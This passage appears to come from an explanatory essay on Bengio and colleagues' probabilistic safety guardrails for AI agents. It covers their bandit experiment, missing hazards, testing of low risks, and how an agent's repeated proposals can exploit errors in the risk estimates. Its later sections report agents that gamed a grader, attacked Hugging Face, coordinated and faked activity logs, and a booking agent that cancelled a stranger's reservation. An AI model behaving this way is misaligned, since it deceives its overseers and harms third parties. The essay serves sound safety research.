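A normalized probability can be compared directly with the threshold C, but it can still be too low for the actions that are most important to block. The theorems of Bengio and colleagues assume an exact posterior over a list of theories that includes the true one. The simulated game in their 2024 paper satisfies both assumptions, so it shows how the guardrails perform when those assumptions hold. Outside the simulation, the list may be incomplete, very low risks are hard to check, and an agent that keeps proposing actions may find one whose risk the guardrail underestimates.

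### The exploding bandit

In machine learning, a bandit is a set of slot-machine arms with unknown payoffs. The simulated bandit has ten arms, each with ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that pay, and actual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. Every episode starts with new random features and a new hidden list.

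The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally probable and updates these probabilities after every reward. Suppose it pulls an arm and gets a reward of 3.5. A list that predicts an average of 4 for that arm then gains on a list that predicts 2 by a factor of

exp( (1.5² − 0.5²) / 2 ) = e ≈ 2.7.

The agent picks each arm with probability proportional to exp(expected reward / 2), so it is 2.7 times as likely to pick an arm with an expected reward of 4 as one with an expected reward of 2.

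The bandit explodes and ends the episode if a reward exceeds a limit E. Bengio and colleagues set E to the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, about 4. The most rewarding arms are therefore the most dangerous, a design meant to imitate cases where the user's aim, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

| Average reward of the arm | Risk per pull | Risk over 25 pulls |
|---|---|---|
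| 1 | 0.13% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 44% |
| 3 | 16% | 99% |
| 4 | 50% | Almost 100% |

The first explosion ends the episode, so the agent never has an example of harm to learn from and has to infer the danger from harmless rewards.

The researchers compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps, with several values of C. One "cheats" by using the true risk of each arm, another averages the risk over the posterior, and the other two apply Propositions 3.3 and 4.5. An episode ends if the guardrail rejects all ten arms.

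| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | Almost none at small C, many at C = 0.1 | Generally higher than with averaging at larger C |
| Average over the posterior | None at small C, frequent at larger C | Generally lower than with the true risk at larger C |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 0 | Few, even at larger C | Low |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher up to a point, but early deaths start to reduce it at C = 0.1 |
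| Proposition 3.3 | Few | Low |

With intermediate values of α, the Proposition 4.5 guardrail performed much like the averaging one. It sometimes had more deaths and less reward, and sometimes the opposite. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the cautious rule offers a better trade-off than averaging.

The table of risks helps explain the deaths under the cheating guardrail. At C = 0.1, the guardrail allows arms with an average reward of up to 2, so each pull carries at most a 2.3% risk. Over 25 pulls at that maximum, the total risk is 44%.

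### Too cautious and not cautious enough

The overcaution at low α starts before the first pull, when all 1,024 lists are equally probable. If α is below 1/1,024, the guardrail keeps every list, including the one in which all ten features pay. Under that list, an arm's average reward equals its number of features, so at C = 10% the guardrail admits only arms with at most two features. Only 56 of the 1,024 possible combinations have so few. The chance that none of the ten arms qualifies is

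(1 − 56/1,024)^10 ≈ 57%.

In more than half of all episodes, the guardrail rejects everything and the agent earns nothing. The averaging guardrail initially admits arms with up to four features and gets stuck at the start in fewer than 1% of episodes. While all the posteriors are equal, the Proposition 3.3 guardrail uses the most alarming list, so it starts as cautious as the guardrail with a very low α.

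Raising α makes the guardrail more useful but weakens its guarantee. The true list has a prior of 1/1,024, so the guaranteed confidence is 1 − 1,024α. For 95% confidence, α must be about 0.00005. Above about 0.001, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee.

Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the estimates were too low. For this test, the agent picked arms uniformly at random over 10,000 episodes, with no rejections and no deaths. For larger α, the estimate was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, but this was because of the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk.

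A likely reason is that the most dangerous arms are riskier than their visible features suggest. For example, an arm with six features, four of which yield reward, has a true risk of 50%. Before the agent has any data, the most probable number of rewarding features is three, which implies a risk of 16%. Averaging over all possible lists of rewarding features gives 27%. Both estimates should improve with more data, but the agent may not survive long enough to collect it. A test that measures only how often a guardrail overestimates risk can therefore miss the underestimates that kill the agent.

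Bengio describes the simulations as toy settings where software can do the Bayesian calculations exactly. The hidden list is always one of the 1,024 candidates, and the agent's prior matches how the researchers generated the list. Together these guarantee that the averaging guardrail's estimates are calibrated over many episodes, but a hospital's guardrail would have neither advantage.

### When the true theory is missing

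If every theory on the list is false, the posterior can still become very confident, as Bengio and colleagues showed with the fair coin and the two false theories, 60% heads and 40% heads. The log-ratio of the two posteriors is

log(0.6 / 0.4) × (heads − tails).

After 1,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 32, which gives odds of about 400,000 to 1 in favour of one false theory over the other. After that many tosses, there is about a 73% chance that one of the two has a posterior above 99%, although which one depends on luck. The posteriors always sum to one, so normalization doesn't reveal the problem. The cautious rule doesn't help much either, because with α = 0.01 the guardrail drops whichever theory has a posterior below 1%.

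For a guardrail, the more worrying case is a list that omits a hazard. Let u be the probability that the list is incomplete in this way. Then

P(harm) ≤ P(harm if the list is complete) + u.

Suppose the guardrail estimates a risk of 0.2% on the assumption that the list is complete. To be sure that the total stays below 1%, the designers need u to be at most 0.8%. A per-step limit of 0.04% keeps a 25-step task under 1%, but u would then have to be below 0.04% even if the estimated risk were zero. Few designers could honestly claim to be 99.96% certain that their list is complete, so a very strict threshold may require more confidence in the model than anyone has.

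The 2026 design reduces this problem by allowing a much wider range of theories. But Bengio and colleagues assume that every future event follows a causal mechanism that governs some past event. This is reasonable for the laws of physics, which don't change, but less reassuring for a new kind of cyberattack, because the data contain little about how its mechanism leads to harm, even if that mechanism may be old. They also assume that nobody has selected the training data adversarially, and they acknowledge that an attacker could corrupt the data or the software that prepares them.

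Energy scores have the same problems. An energy-based model that has never learned about a hazard won't reliably give it a low energy.

### How many trials a low risk needs

Even a correct estimate is hard to confirm if the risk is very low. Suppose the designers want to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the actions their guardrail admits cause harm. They need about 30,000 independent trials without harm, by the same calculation that gave 299 for a 1% limit. At 100 actions a day, the test takes 300 days. It takes longer if the designers decide in advance to allow one or two harms.

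| Most harms allowed | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |

A safe guardrail can easily fail the shortest test, which requires 30,000 trials without harm. If the true risk is one in 20,000, half the limit, the guardrail has only a 22% chance of passing. If the risk is one in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

One shortcut is to test the parts of a system separately. Suppose patients' records are lost only if a copy is corrupt and an alarm also fails. If each part passes 299 trials without a failure, the designers can be at least 90% confident that both failure rates are below 1%. If the two failures are independent, the risk of losing records is then below one in 10,000. But if the same power cut can cause both, the true risk could be close to 1%, and the separate tests might not reveal it.

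These numbers are the same for a cut-off on energy, because the designers count harms among admitted actions, whatever score the guardrail used to admit them. Under either approach, nobody can run 30,000 trials of a catastrophe. A low estimate for such an event must rest on knowledge of how the harm could happen, so it again matters whether the list of theories is complete.

### How selection exploits errors

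The actions that reach a guardrail aren't a random sample, because an agent can keep searching after a rejection. Suppose every proposed action has a 5% probability of harm, the threshold C is 1%, and the guardrail's estimates have random errors in log-odds with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An error of one standard deviation changes the estimate from 5% to either 1.9% or 12.5%.

The log-odds of 5% and 1% are −2.94 and −4.60, so a proposal passes if the error is below −1.65. This happens for about 5% of proposals. Among 100 independent proposals, the chance that at least one passes is

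1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99%.

| Standard deviation of the error | Chance that one proposal passes | Chance that at least one of 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 5% |
| 1 | 5% | 99% |
| 2 | 20% | Almost 100% |

Repeated attempts help the agent less if the errors are related. If all 100 proposals share the same error, the chance that any of them passes stays at 5%. Small variations of one plan are probably closer to this case than 100 unrelated plans are.

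Even a perfectly calibrated guardrail can fail if the agent selects among the proposals it approves. For example, a guardrail might assign a 0.5% risk to each of 200 proposals and approve them all. If one is certain to do harm and the other 199 are harmless, the estimate is exactly right on average. But if the harmful proposal also frees the most disk space, an agent that always chooses the proposal that frees the most will do harm every time.

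The agent's choice in this example depends on the link between disk space and harm, which the guardrail doesn't account for. If the guardrail had all the agent's information and an exact posterior based on the right prior, the agent's choice would add no information, and the guardrail's estimates would stay calibrated for the chosen actions. The bandit simulation meets these conditions, so it couldn't reveal the problem. A trained neural network, however, has errors that a capable agent could learn to find.

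Energies are equally vulnerable, because random errors in the energy gap become errors in log-odds when multiplied by β, so the same arithmetic applies. A planner that minimizes an energy or a cost directly can search for mistakes even more efficiently, because it gets a score for every plan it considers rather than only a yes or no.

Recent incidents show that agents look for ways around checks. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, review the July attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks. The agents had found a way to calculate the right answers without doing the tasks. The automated grader checked only the answers, but the agents believed it would also examine their activity records and reject answers obtained this way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked.

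About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack. This communication could make selection worse, because an agent that discovers an error in a guardrail can tell the others. The agents also developed ways to make an activity record show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7% of the agents examined had tried this on a small scale. Even a well-calibrated guardrail would estimate the risk of the wrong action if it received the false command.

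The problem also arises outside security tests. Lu and Bengio describe an Australian who asked his AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. When the user told it to undo the cancellation, it couldn't. The user hadn't suggested removing anybody, so designers who tested a guardrail on ordinary requests might not have thought to include this action.

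### Adding a safety margin

The 2026 paper allows for errors in the estimates by adding a safety margin, which lowers the cut-off from C to C − δ (Claim 4.18). Here δ is a bound on the Predictor's error that must hold with high probability, not the δ of the 2024 theorems. Bengio and colleagues expect this bound to shrink as developers use more computing power on the Predictor.

The margin has to be smaller than the threshold. With C = 1% and δ = 1 percentage point, the guardrail blocks everything. The text classifiers that He and colleagues tested in 2021 had average calibration errors of 6 to 10 percentage points, and a margin that large would also block everything. For the per-step limit of 0.04%, δ would have to be below 0.04 percentage points.

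A margin in log-odds is easier to apply to small risks. The next table uses the example with 5% proposals and errors with a standard deviation of 1. It adds an action that the designers would want to allow, with a true risk of 0.1%.

| Highest estimate that passes | Chance that a 5% action passes | Chance that at least one of 100 such actions passes | Chance that a 0.1% action passes |
|---|---|---|---|
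| 1% | 5% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.24% | 0.1% | 10% | 81% |
| 0.13% | 0.01% | 1% | 60% |

A stricter cut-off therefore works against 100 attempts, but it also blocks 40% of the actions with a risk of 0.1%. The designer also has to know the size of the errors and roughly how many attempts the agent will make. An agent that can make 10,000 attempts would still have about a 66% chance of getting an action with a 5% risk past the strictest cut-off in the table.

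The 2026 paper also defines a kind of failure that is relevant to a fixed threshold. For a chosen level ρ, a Predictor fails on a query if its estimate is below ρ/2 when the posterior probability is above ρ. With ρ = 2%, a failure is an estimate below 1% when the posterior probability is above 2%. The definition treats overconfidence near 100% in the same way. By Proposition 4.14, the share of such failures tends to zero as training continues.

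The proposition follows almost directly from Assumption 4.13, which is that the Predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all queries that come up in use. As stated, this includes queries that result from an agent's search for loopholes. The assumption is therefore demanding, because such a search can make queries common that are rare in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a Predictor with limited training may be overconfident on some rare queries. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails when new experiments test it under untried conditions, and they suggest wider margins where safety is critical.

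Such a margin protects only against the gap between the estimate and the posterior. If the posterior itself is too low because a hazard is missing from the theories or the data, the guardrail can meet the condition in Claim 4.18 and still allow a dangerous action.

### Maximizing over theories, and using other checks

The cautious rule from 2024 protects better against selection. Proposition 4.5 bounds the risk of every possible action at the same time, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as the agent proposes more actions. Even if an agent tried a million actions, the probability that any of them ever has a higher true risk than the guardrail's estimate would still be at most δ, the chance that the data are misleading.

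This is an advantage over a guarantee about the average proposal. However, it requires the software to find every theory that passes the plausibility cut-off, in addition to the assumption about the true theory. If the search misses a theory that predicts a high probability of harm, the estimate can be too low, and an agent can look for actions where this happens.

In Lu and Bengio's architecture, the Predictor is one of several safeguards, along with ordinary software controls, independent verifiers and limits on the agent's permissions. In their example, an agent proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the vulnerability, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and the system compares these estimates with thresholds people set in advance. The system can then allow the patch, request a new plan or refer the decision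 to a person. The design also includes a monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel, so that the agent can't tamper with the monitor or learn from its responses.

Extra checks reduce the selection problem but may not eliminate it. If an action has a 5% chance of passing the first check and a 10% chance of passing a second, independent check, it has a 0.5% chance of passing both. Among 100 such proposals, the chance that at least one passes both is still 39%. Lu and Bengio describe the safeguards as only partially independent, which would make the benefit smaller.

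### What remains open

In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues list six open problems. Three are how to estimate the posterior efficiently, how to search efficiently for a cautious theory, and how to correct for the errors of a learned predictor. The other three are how to limit overcaution, work with partial theories, and turn a description of harm into a random variable.

For the posterior, they suggest amortized inference, which means training a neural network in advance so that it can quickly give the guardrail approximate answers. For the search, they suggest sampling theories at a low temperature. For example, the software could sample theories in proportion to a power of posterior times risk, where a higher power means a lower temperature. The three theories about the hospital's backups had products of 0.09%, 0.16% and 0.40%. Sampling in proportion to these products picks the theory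 with the largest product 62% of the time, and sampling in proportion to their fourth powers picks it 97% of the time. With only three theories, the software could compare them all, but sampling might help when there are too many to list.

The last problem on their list includes how to make sure that the agent "has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator". The safety margin in the 2026 paper makes some progress on errors in general, but it doesn't solve this problem, and the paper's formal guarantee doesn't cover adversarial queries. As future work, Bengio and colleagues propose a separate estimator of the Predictor's error, so that the guardrail could become stricter when an estimate is unreliable.

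The empirical evidence for the approach is thin. The bandit experiment tests the decision rules with exact probabilities, and its code is public. The 2026 paper contains no experiments with a trained Predictor. It cites a study by some of the same researchers, which found that language models recognize noise applied to their internal activations. That finding is relevant to whether a model can detect that it is being tested or trained, but not to whether its risk estimates are accurate.

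Bengio and colleagues describe several tests for a future system. Developers could ask the Predictor about a claim both as a fact and as something a person has said, and check that it distinguishes the two. They could also paraphrase or translate a question to see whether the answer changes, or check whether the Predictor gives consistent probabilities to statements that contradict or imply one another. These tests would reveal some errors, but a Predictor could pass them all and still underestimate a risk in every language.

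Developers could directly test the estimates at a 1% threshold for harms they can safely simulate. They could collect 180 independent actions to which the Predictor assigns a risk of about 1%, and count how many do harm. The chance of seeing at most four harms is about 96% if the true risk is 1%, but only about 5% if the true risk is 5%. The test would be informative about selection only if the actions came from an agent trying to get past the guardrail.
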